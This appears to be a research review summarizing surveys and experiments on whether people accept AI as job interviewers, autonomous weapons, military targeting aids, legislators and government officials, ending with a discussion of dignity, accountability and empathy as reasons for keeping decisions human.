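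The AI may have done better because it was more thorough, covering an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. Speed may also have helped, because the AI could interview people as soon as they received the invitation, and applicants in this industry often apply to several recruiters at once.

Most applicants didn't seem to mind the AI. They accepted job offers about as often after an AI interview (92 percent) as after a human one (94 percent), and were as willing to recommend the company. They found the AI interviews less natural, and 5 percent of those interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. About 3 percent of applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with about 6 percent after a human one. This fits the idea that some people expect less prejudice from a machine, but only 14 percent of the applicants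 who received the survey completed it, and only 22 of those with a human interviewer reported discrimination.

Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI. In SurveyMonkey's poll, only 6 percent of Americans were comfortable with AI conducting interviews. A poll of the general public can therefore be a poor guide to what applicants will do. The contrast doesn't prove that people act against their stated preferences, because the two samples differ in country, age and circumstances.

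The 78 percent who chose the AI were choosing who would ask the questions, and they knew that a human would judge the answers. Whichever interviewer they chose, a human made the final decision, and the AI did not recommend whom to hire. Their choice does not show that applicants would accept an AI that decides, because someone could choose the AI interviewer and still strongly oppose AI-only hiring decisions.

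Jabarian and Henkel think convenience may also be a primary reason applicants chose the AI, since applicants could speak to it whenever they liked. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 percent still chose it, compared with 77 percent of those who expected a good effect. The way the company offered the choice probably mattered too. If applicants didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so some may have chosen the AI because they were already talking to it. Recruiters directly asked people who applied in person, and 69 percent of them chose the AI, compared with 82 percent of those who applied remotely.

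Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on tests than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language compared with 3.37. Weaker candidates may have expected an easier or less embarrassing conversation. To find out whether applicants would accept an AI hiring manager, an employer would have to let them choose whether a recruiter or an AI makes the decision, with interviews equally quick to arrange either way.

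## Would people accept AI soldiers and weapons that choose their targets?

Most people accept some military uses of AI but are much less willing to let a weapon choose whom to attack. Their opposition depends heavily on what they are told about the weapon. In one American experiment, only 7 percent of participants preferred an autonomous drone to a piloted one, but far more did when they read that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

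### Piloted drones, AI advice and autonomous weapons

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that detects enemy radar and dives into it. Once it finds a target that fits its program, the people who launched it can't call it off.

With an autonomous weapon, AI alone decides whom to kill. A remotely piloted drone also has no crew on board, but its pilot decides what to hit. When AI only recommends targets, an officer decides whether to attack them.

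In a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, which Biały and colleagues summarize, 71 percent of respondents would rather see their country wage war with remotely operated weapons than with autonomous ones. Sixty percent would also rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons, so many people want a human in control even when that human is an enemy.

### Polls on banning autonomous weapons

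The polling company Ipsos has asked adults in many countries whether they support or oppose the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war.

| Survey | Oppose | Support | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

In the 2018 survey of 26 countries, opposition was strongest in Turkey (78 percent) and in South Korea and Hungary (74 percent each), according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). Support was strongest in India (50 percent) and Israel (41 percent). The most recent survey had 20,505 respondents in 28 countries, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The list of countries changed between surveys, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

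The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on these weapons, commissioned the last two surveys. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, acknowledges in *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) that the samples represented the general population in only 18 of the 28 countries. Human Rights Watch (2019) also described the 2018 result as opposition to developing autonomous weapons, while Ipsos reports opposition to using them. Someone might oppose using such weapons but still want their government to develop them as a deterrent.

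The question's lack of context is a bigger problem than its sponsor. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point out that polls like these often ask about autonomous weapons without describing a situation, so some of the opposition may come from people who dislike all weapons.

People seem to oppose autonomous weapons even after hearing the arguments for them. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 American adults and showed them the best arguments for and against a treaty banning the weapons. At least 60 percent found each argument against the treaty convincing, including the argument that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Even so, 74 percent favored a treaty with an international agency to enforce it (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Support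 was 81 percent in 2024. Republicans and Democrats favored the treaty about equally.

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka saw no substantive progress by 2023. But in November 2026 states agreed to begin drafting international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

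### Military AI in 2026

Armies use AI for much more than autonomous weapons. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The table gives the average ratings for four of the countries.

| What AI does | China | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
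|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.50 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.08 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.47 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 4.94 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.52 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Identifies potential targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 4.67 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 5.40 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.45 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 3.89 |

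The autonomous weapon had the lowest rating in each of the nine countries, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. This looks much more favorable than the Ipsos results. One reason may be the wording. The item described a "defense system" that attacks enemy units on the battlefield, so respondents may not have pictured civilians. The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge, including 22 percent of Americans and a third of the French. Opinion may have changed since 2021, because both sides' use of drones in Ukraine has made such weapons more familiar.

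The same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Americans' agreement averaged 6.05 out of 7, yet they rated a weapon that makes such decisions slightly above the midpoint. Many people apparently endorse the general rule but make an exception when the weapon is defensive or the targets are enemy troops.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that this kind of principled opposition was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses. Stronger opposition was associated with lower ratings of the autonomous weapon, but the belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strongly associated with those ratings. People who were more willing to use military force in general also rated the six uses more favorably.

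American forces reportedly used AI to select targets in their 2026 air strikes on Iran. Public support for using AI in targeting may depend on small differences in wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 51 percent of Americans opposed the military using AI to "select" targets and 36 percent supported it. In the nine-country survey, Americans gave AI that "identifies potential" targets a fairly favorable 4.85. "Select" can mean that AI makes the choice, while "potential" suggests that somebody else will. The polls also differ in method, since Quinnipiac interviewed a probability sample of 1,397 people by telephone and the nine-country survey used online panels.

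Young adults are the most opposed to AI choosing targets. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent of adults born after 1996 were against it, whereas people born before 1946 favored it by 47 to 32 percent. Adults under 30 were also the most uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI, so the age gap may not be specific to war.

Several other American polls concern a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with the company, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

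The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults during the same dispute and reported it in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). According to the accompanying memo (ITIF, 2026), 53 percent would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29 percent would require them to give the military full access. These answers are weak evidence about autonomous weapons because they combine views on the weapons with views on surveillance and on whether a company or the government should set the limits.

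### Protecting troops and keeping up with rivals

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about how firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons. The dispute has legal consequences because the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocols, prohibits methods of warfare that violate the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate them.

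Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to test the campaigners' claim and found that about 55 percent opposed weapons that choose their own targets. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she reports that people who were unsure also tended to favor caution. Michael Horowitz built on her survey with an experiment that added details about what the weapons would do.

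Among Horowitz's American participants, 41 percent supported the weapons when they were offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and were more effective. Because both purpose and effectiveness changed, we can't tell from these two figures which mattered more. Support also rose when other countries or violent groups were developing the same weapons.

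Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, defended the experiment against Carpenter's criticism. The two disagree partly about whether public conscience means people's judgment of a weapon in general or what they would tolerate when their own soldiers are in danger. A poll without a scenario is a reasonable measure of the general judgment, but it overstates people's opposition when their soldiers are in danger. An experiment that mentions only the weapon's advantages could understate that opposition.

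Later surveys also suggest that other countries' behavior affects people's views. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed if people believed another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favorable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may consider AI too powerful to leave to an adversary, though their data can't test this.

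People can want to keep up with rivals and also want a ban, because a treaty would restrict other countries too. Someone could support American autonomous weapons as long as China has them and still prefer that neither country had them.

Protecting troops may matter less to people outside the United States, or when a human controls the weapon. In experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany, the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly affect support for drone strikes compared with conventional operations (Alparone et al., 2025, *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*).

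### Choosing the drone that kills fewer civilians

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether people would accept an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes. In June 2022, 999 American volunteers read about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. A commander planned to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and participants chose whether he should use a drone whose human pilot would pick the targets or one whose computer program would.

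All participants read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the story:

1. There was no information about which drone was more likely to make this mistake.
2. Data from earlier operations showed the same risk for both drones.
3. The risk was the same, and officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians.
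4. The piloted drone had a modestly higher risk.
5. The piloted drone had a much higher risk.

In the first group, 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other differences as odds ratios, so the remaining percentages in this table are approximations calculated from those ratios.

| Information about risk to civilians | Change in odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Implied share choosing it |
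|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Equal risk | 2.0 times the odds with no information | 13% |
| Piloted drone modestly riskier | 10.2 times the odds with equal risk | 61% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | 1.2 times the odds when modestly riskier | 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy changed many people's choice, but a much larger one had no significant further effect. This suggests that roughly a third of participants would keep the human pilot even if more civilians died as a result. They may object on principle or may not have believed the data.

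The experiment did not let participants reject both drones, so someone who opposes autonomous weapons might have reluctantly picked the strike that endangered fewer civilians. The results therefore show that many people put civilian lives ahead of human control, but not that they want armies to buy autonomous weapons.

The effect also appears outside the United States and with targets other than terrorists. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied the targeting risk and the enemy, which was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, as it was in most comparisons in the nine-country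 survey.

### Errors, accountability and dignity

The reasons opponents give suggest a different conclusion from the drone experiment. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66 percent of opponents thought letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53 percent thought the weapons would be unaccountable. Only 42 percent worried about technical failures.

Most people expect autonomous weapons to make more errors. In a separate survey, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 Americans how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average estimates were about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. In the main experiment, a majority of those who preferred the piloted drone without any risk information mentioned concerns about errors when they explained their choice in their own words. But even people who thought the two drones were equally accurate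 tended to prefer the piloted one, so expected errors can't be the only reason.

Accountability had less influence on their choices. Adding that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone, though that one sentence may have been too vague to reassure anybody. Of another 1,037 participants, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. That analysis used only about 160 people and compared eight possible concerns at once, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

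The evidence on dignity depends on how researchers define it. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants rated statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Those who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This correlation is partly circular, because the statement is itself an objection to autonomous weapons. When researchers asked the 1,037 participants directly, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one, but 41 percent thought killing by a computer program was less ethical.

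Concern about errors is therefore the reason for opposition with the strongest experimental support. Many people also object on moral grounds, but they say that humans should make the decision to kill, rather than citing the victim's dignity. One participant thought that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Most seem willing to set this objection aside if a human pilot would endanger more civilians. The story about insurgents did not address whether they would also give up a pilot's ability to refuse an order.

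### What soldiers think

Carpenter's 2013 survey, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops opposed them most, even though people who would fight alongside the weapons might be expected to welcome the protection.

A national survey usually includes few active-duty troops, so their exact position is uncertain. The result is also 13 years old and predates the widespread use of cheap attack drones. Still, the troops' opposition makes it harder to dismiss public opposition as ignorance of war. Soldiers may doubt that the weapons would work, fear being hit by them or object to losing control over killing, but the survey's headline result doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

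### AI and nuclear launch

Some evidence shows how people react to automated nuclear threats, but not whether they would approve of AI making launch decisions for their own country. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that humans controlled the launch, and others read that a computer system would launch automatically if it detected an intervention.

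Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. Members of Parliament didn't find the automated threat more believable on average, but they were 9 points more willing to back down. If the members were split equally between the two versions, only about 50 or 60 read each one, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

People may back down from an automated system because they think it is dangerous, so these results don't show that people accept such systems. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating nuclear launch, even though their experiment suggests it could help a government coerce its enemies. A poll on acceptance would have to ask whether people want their own government to use AI in early warning, in advice to leaders or in the launch decision.

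## Would people accept AI legislators and officials?

Many people accept AI for routine government paperwork, but few would let it make laws. In a 2021 poll, about half of the European respondents favored giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but later surveys that asked the question more plainly found much less support. People want lawmaking kept for humans almost as strongly as they do criminal sentencing.

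### The 2021 poll on parliamentary seats

In January 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 members of online panels in eleven countries, nine of them European, for *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). They asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the freed seats to "an artificial intelligence algorithm" that "would have access to your data to maximise ...". In Europe, 16 percent were strongly in favor and 35 percent somewhat in favor.

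| Country | In favor |
|---|---|
| China | 75% |
| Spain | 66% |
| Italy | 59% |
| Estonia | 56% |
| Poland | 55% |
| France | 52% |
| Sweden | 47% |
| Germany | 46% |
| Netherlands | 44% |
| United States | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 31% |

With about 250 respondents per country, the margin of error would be around 6 points even for a random sample, so it is unclear whether French opinion was for or against. The European total of 51 percent matches a simple average of the nine national figures, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population would lower the total by only about a point.

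The wording is a bigger problem. As König (2023) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, someone who thinks parliament has too many members could support the proposal for that reason alone. Respondents also had to imagine an algorithm that already served their interests, but voters usually worry about whether a representative will do so. The published answers don't include "I don't know", which 41 percent of Europeans chose for another question in the same survey.

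The university announced the result under the headline *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The headline overstates the result, since a respondent could want an algorithm to hold only a few seats.

The same university had polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries in January 2019. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for guiding decisions about their country, according to Quartz's *Could AI make better policy than politicians?*. That is half the later figure, but only the later question offered people a smaller parliament, so support didn't necessarily double in two years.

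### From routine paperwork to lawmaking

König asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI in government, without proposing to cut the number of politicians:

1. Routine administrative tasks.
2. Complex administrative tasks.
3. Helping to prepare political decisions, for example in ministries.
4. Helping members of parliament with their decisions.
5. Making decisions that politicians would otherwise make.
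6. Running as a candidate in elections.

Support was lower for uses that gave AI more authority. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint of the five-point scale, and very few people supported the last two uses.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in Britain and Japan about four of these uses in November 2024. *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025) covers parliament, and *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) covers government offices. Both papers draw on the same surveys, with about 990 Britons and more than 2,100 Japanese in each analysis. Respondents rated their support from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

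| Use of AI | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

In Japan, support falls by about 0.3 points at each step. In Britain, it is almost the same for complex office work and for helping members of parliament, but drops by 0.7 points when AI replaces them. Nearly four in five Britons did not support replacement at all. The word "robots" may have put some of them off, but it can't explain why almost half rejected even AI that helps members of parliament.

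This resistance to AI assistance is unusual. Most hospital patients wanted AI to contribute to a diagnosis as long as a physician decided, but the average ratings for AI assistance in parliament were below the midpoint in both Britain and Japan. By this measure, people object more to AI in elected roles than in doctors' work. However, the questions differ, and someone who rates AI assistance a 2 may dislike it without wanting to forbid it.

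British graduates were more likely than other Britons to support AI assistance in parliament, but slightly less likely to support replacing politicians with AI. Familiarity with technology therefore doesn't seem to make people equally open to every use of AI.

### Better decisions than politicians

Some people think AI could make better decisions than politicians but still don't want it to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues in 2026. About 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides for them. Even if all of them were among the 37 percent, about nine in ten of that larger group did not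 choose this option.

Few wanted another person to decide for them either (8.4 percent). Half chose to decide for themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. This may be realistic for a town's parks budget, but a national parliament votes on far more questions than most citizens have time to study.

The survey found slightly less opposition to AI making laws than to AI sentencing criminals. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66 percent of participants still thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 71 percent thought it should never set a criminal sentence.

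Two thirds of the participants were under 35, and all had reliable internet access, so the percentages don't represent the world's population. The share who think AI could outperform politicians also varies between rounds. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reported 37 percent in an earlier comparison with government. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, gives 58 percent for a comparison with local elected representatives. People may have a lower opinion of local politicians than of government, but a 21-point difference is a reason not to rely on any one of these figures.

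### Participation and results

Political scientists distinguish several sources of legitimacy, the quality that makes people regard a government as deserving support. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence on decisions, above all through elections, while output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Many researchers add a third source, a fair and open procedure. Citizens can't vote an algorithm out of office, but they might accept it if it governed well enough.

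Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested this with the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 unpaid volunteers from a German research panel read a text about the budget and saw a chart of how the money would be divided. The budget was the same for everyone, but the final paragraph gave one of three accounts of who decided it:

1. EU politicians decided, as they do now.
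2. An AI system proposed the budget and politicians passed it.
3. An AI system decided by itself.

Participants used five-point scales to rate how much influence people like them had, how fair and appropriate the procedure was, whether the budget would achieve its goals, and how far they accepted it. The table shows how much these ratings differed from those for politicians alone.

| Rating | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI alone |
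|---|---|---|
| Citizens' participation | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the procedure | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Achievement of goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

Participants rated AI alone worse on every measure, including the two that concern results, although Starke and Lünich had expected people to think AI would achieve the EU's goals better than politicians. Participants thought less of an identical budget when an algorithm had set it, so an AI government might get little credit even for good policies.

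When politicians passed the AI's proposal, participants rated the procedure and results about as highly as when politicians did everything. They still thought citizens had less influence, even though elected politicians voted in both cases. They may have assumed that politicians would rarely reject the AI's proposals. On a five-point scale, they rated the politicians' role at 3.4, compared with 4.5 when no AI was involved.

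The participants were better educated than the public and were judging the AI of 2019. Some also seem to have missed how completely the AI replaced politicians, since the group that read about AI alone still rated the politicians' role at 2.6. A clearer description might have widened the gaps.

In three British studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Haesevoets and colleagues found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred AI that advises these groups to AI that decides alone. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary, people trusted AI nearly as much as human experts on efficiency and performance. Doubts about competence are therefore unlikely to be the only reason people want AI to have so little weight.

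But many people would give AI a share of the decision. In a 2024 study described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), more than 60 percent approved of an arrangement in which AI has 25 percent of the weight and politicians have 75 percent. This would give AI more power than it may seem. Suppose a council scores a new road from 0 to 100 and builds it if the weighted score exceeds 50. The politicians give it 45 and the AI gives it 90:

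0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 90 = 56.25

The council builds the road, although the politicians alone would have rejected it. If the AI had only given advice, they could have ignored its score. Some people who approved of the 25 percent share probably did not mean to let AI overrule elected politicians.

### Distrust of politicians

Oscar Jonsson, who directed IE's research center, linked the 2021 result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). If he is right, the people who trust politicians least should be the most willing to replace them with AI.

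Surveys of individuals give Jonsson's explanation little support. In Britain, Pickering and colleagues found no significant relation between trust in government and support for AI that makes decisions in place of politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more favorable to such AI, the opposite of what Jonsson's explanation predicts. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of AI that assists members of parliament. People who distrust the government may also distrust any AI it would install.

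König found, as expected, that Germans who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to let AI replace politicians, though the relation was weak. Feeling alienated from politics made no clear difference once he accounted for other attitudes. People with a populist view of democracy, who want politics to carry out a single will of the people, were less favorable to AI. Those who think politics should simply give people whatever they currently want were more willing, as were those who would leave politics to professional politicians. All the attitudes and personal characteristics König measured explained only 16 percent of the variation in willingness.

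Germans who wanted experts to run the country were no more willing than others to hand politicians' decisions to AI. König suggests they were thinking of human experts.

Distrust may still explain part of IE's result, because its question offered fewer politicians as well as an algorithm. But people who feel ignored can also want a greater say for themselves. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 49 percent said that one of the main obstacles to having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view wouldn't change anything. More than three quarters said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household.

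### Who would build and control the system

IE did not specify in its question who would build the algorithm or decide what counted as a citizen's interests. Support would probably have been lower if it had named a company. Horvath and colleagues (2023) showed Britons descriptions of AI-based public services, varying several features at once. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary, support fell significantly when private companies were involved or when it was unclear how data would be shared. It rose when the system was accurate, transparent and open to appeal. The experiment was about services, so it is only indirect evidence about AI legislators, but a company that controlled votes in parliament would have much more power than one that ran a benefits website.

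Agnew reports that Global Dialogues participants trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted companies. Companies build the best-known chatbots, so some people may not think about the company behind a chatbot until a question mentions it.

### Benefits, taxes and visas

People are more willing to let AI take over an official's decisions than a judge's or a doctor's. In a 2021 survey, IE University asked people whether they would rather have a human or AI make five decisions about them. Among Europeans, 33 percent chose AI for a work visa, 30 percent for welfare payments and 25 percent for a mortgage. No more than 20 percent chose it for either bail or a medical diagnosis.

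Even the lowest of these figures is higher than the share of Americans who accepted AI-only decisions in the Rutgers survey (under 10 percent). Before asking the question, IE told respondents that AI is often more accurate than humans, and it did not offer a human who uses AI as an option. The order of the five decisions is therefore more informative than the percentages.

Visa and welfare decisions may seem suitable for AI because officials are supposed to make them by applying fixed rules. Some applicants might also prefer a machine to an official they expect to be slow or unfriendly. Support for AI was highest in Spain for welfare payments (41 percent) and in Estonia for visas (45 percent), while fewer than a quarter of Britons chose AI for either.

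Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when the state uses AI successfully. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain, and each read three short stories, about tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added one of three risks:

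1. The state loses its human expertise and can no longer manage without AI.
2. People can't fully challenge the AI's decisions.
3. Nobody can properly examine how the AI reaches its decisions.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened the feeling that people were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a seven-point scale.

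The added risks had a much larger effect. Each raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4, and trust in government fell below its level in the stories about human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of participants who read about these risks wanted the state to use less AI, whereas 45 percent of those who read about human officials wanted it to use more. The results were similar for taxes, welfare and bail, so the effect is not limited to courts.

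Wuttke and colleagues conclude that AI's early success in government could undermine itself, because wider use would make people more aware of the risks. Their experiment shows that people react strongly to a description of the risks, but it doesn't show that experience with AI would have the same effect. None of the stories included a remedy that a government could adopt, such as adding an appeals process or keeping enough trained staff to take over. The researchers measured trust in government immediately after each story, so the changes may not have lasted.

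Britons are divided about AI in public services. In a survey of more than 2,000 adults, 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41 percent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there (Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). Norwegians may be more receptive. The 20 people interviewed for *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* were generally positive about a prototype welfare service, which the researchers attribute partly to high trust in government and to the human staff who remained involved. So few interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they fit the finding that trust in government makes people more open to AI.

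### AI candidates and ministers

Voters have occasionally been able to choose an AI in a real election. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" ran more than once. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that it received only 516 votes in 2022, fewer than before. Other AI politicians, such as SAM in New Zealand and Leader Lars in Denmark, also got more attention from the media than from voters.

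These results are weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because candidates without an established party usually get few votes. But they show that the support in IE's poll hasn't turned into votes for actual AI candidates. Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but voters had no say in the appointment, so it doesn't show whether they accept an AI minister.

Some researchers would rather give every citizen a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and votes for them than hand power to a single AI representative. But people seem reluctant to let AI stand in for them. In the 2026 Global Dialogues, 27 percent of respondents would let an AI represent their arguments, and fewer than 10 percent would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

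## What reasons do people give, and which ones predict their answers?

Dignity, accountability, empathy and accuracy recur throughout the research as reasons for keeping a decision human. Accuracy has the best experimental support, because information about it changes many people's choices. The other three are harder to measure, and the few experiments that have varied them found little effect.

People who oppose AI parole boards may say that a computer has no compassion, and a survey may find that people who consider computers unfeeling oppose these boards more than others do. That belief still might not cause their opposition, because someone who already dislikes the idea may look for faults in the computer. To test whether it does, researchers have to vary how compassionate the AI seems and see whether people's answers change.

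### Dignity

One principle-based objection to letting machines decide concerns dignity, which is a person's standing as someone with his own reasons and point of view, whom others may not treat as a mere object. A judge who sentences a man also blames him on behalf of a community to which they both belong. A machine might give him the same sentence, but on this view it can't blame him or recognize him as a person.

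Few researchers ask about dignity directly. They usually measure something close to it, such as how much people value a hearing, whether they complain of being reduced to a number, or whether they think a machine will overlook what is unique about them ("uniqueness neglect"). All of these also involve accuracy, since a defendant who thinks a program will overlook his circumstances may fear a wrong decision rather than an insult to his dignity.

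When Rosendorf and colleagues asked people directly, most saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of drone. Courts may be different, because the person affected expects to be heard.

### Accountability

A decision maker is accountable if others can demand an explanation and impose a penalty for a wrong decision. A careless judge can lose his reputation or his office, but an AI has neither to lose, and the company that built it, the court that bought it and the official who approved its ruling can each blame the others. Greater accuracy wouldn't fully answer this objection to AI judges, because the few defendants they wronged would still have nobody to hold responsible.

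In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) expect people to see robots as more responsible for wrongdoing as robots become more autonomous. They think this will depend on whether a robot seems aware of its situation and seems to act intentionally. But blaming a robot does not compensate its victim, and it may let the people who deployed the robot escape blame.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) was an early attempt to compare accountability with other reasons. It collected about 1,000 answers from Americans on Mechanical Turk about 100 tasks, from diagnosing flu to serving on a jury. Participants chose how much control AI should have over one task and rated statements about it, including that "someone needs to be held accountable" for mistakes. Agreement with that statement had no significant relation to how much control they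 would give AI.

This result is only weak evidence against accountability as a reason. The statement was not about whether AI would make it harder to hold someone responsible, and people may want a responsible person for nearly every serious task, including those they would share with AI. The drone experiment tested accountability more directly, and promising to hold officers responsible made no significant difference there either.

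### Empathy

Empathy means sensing what another person feels and being moved by it. The case for requiring it is strongest when a decision calls for mercy. A parole board has to judge whether a prisoner's remorse is genuine and what his release would mean to his victims, and a decision maker that has never felt guilt or fear may not understand either.

The best-known research on this idea is Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). They ran nine studies with online volunteers, mostly from the United States and Canada. In the main experiments, some participants read that a human made a life-changing decision, and others read that a machine made it. All of them rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that decision maker to decide.

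| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

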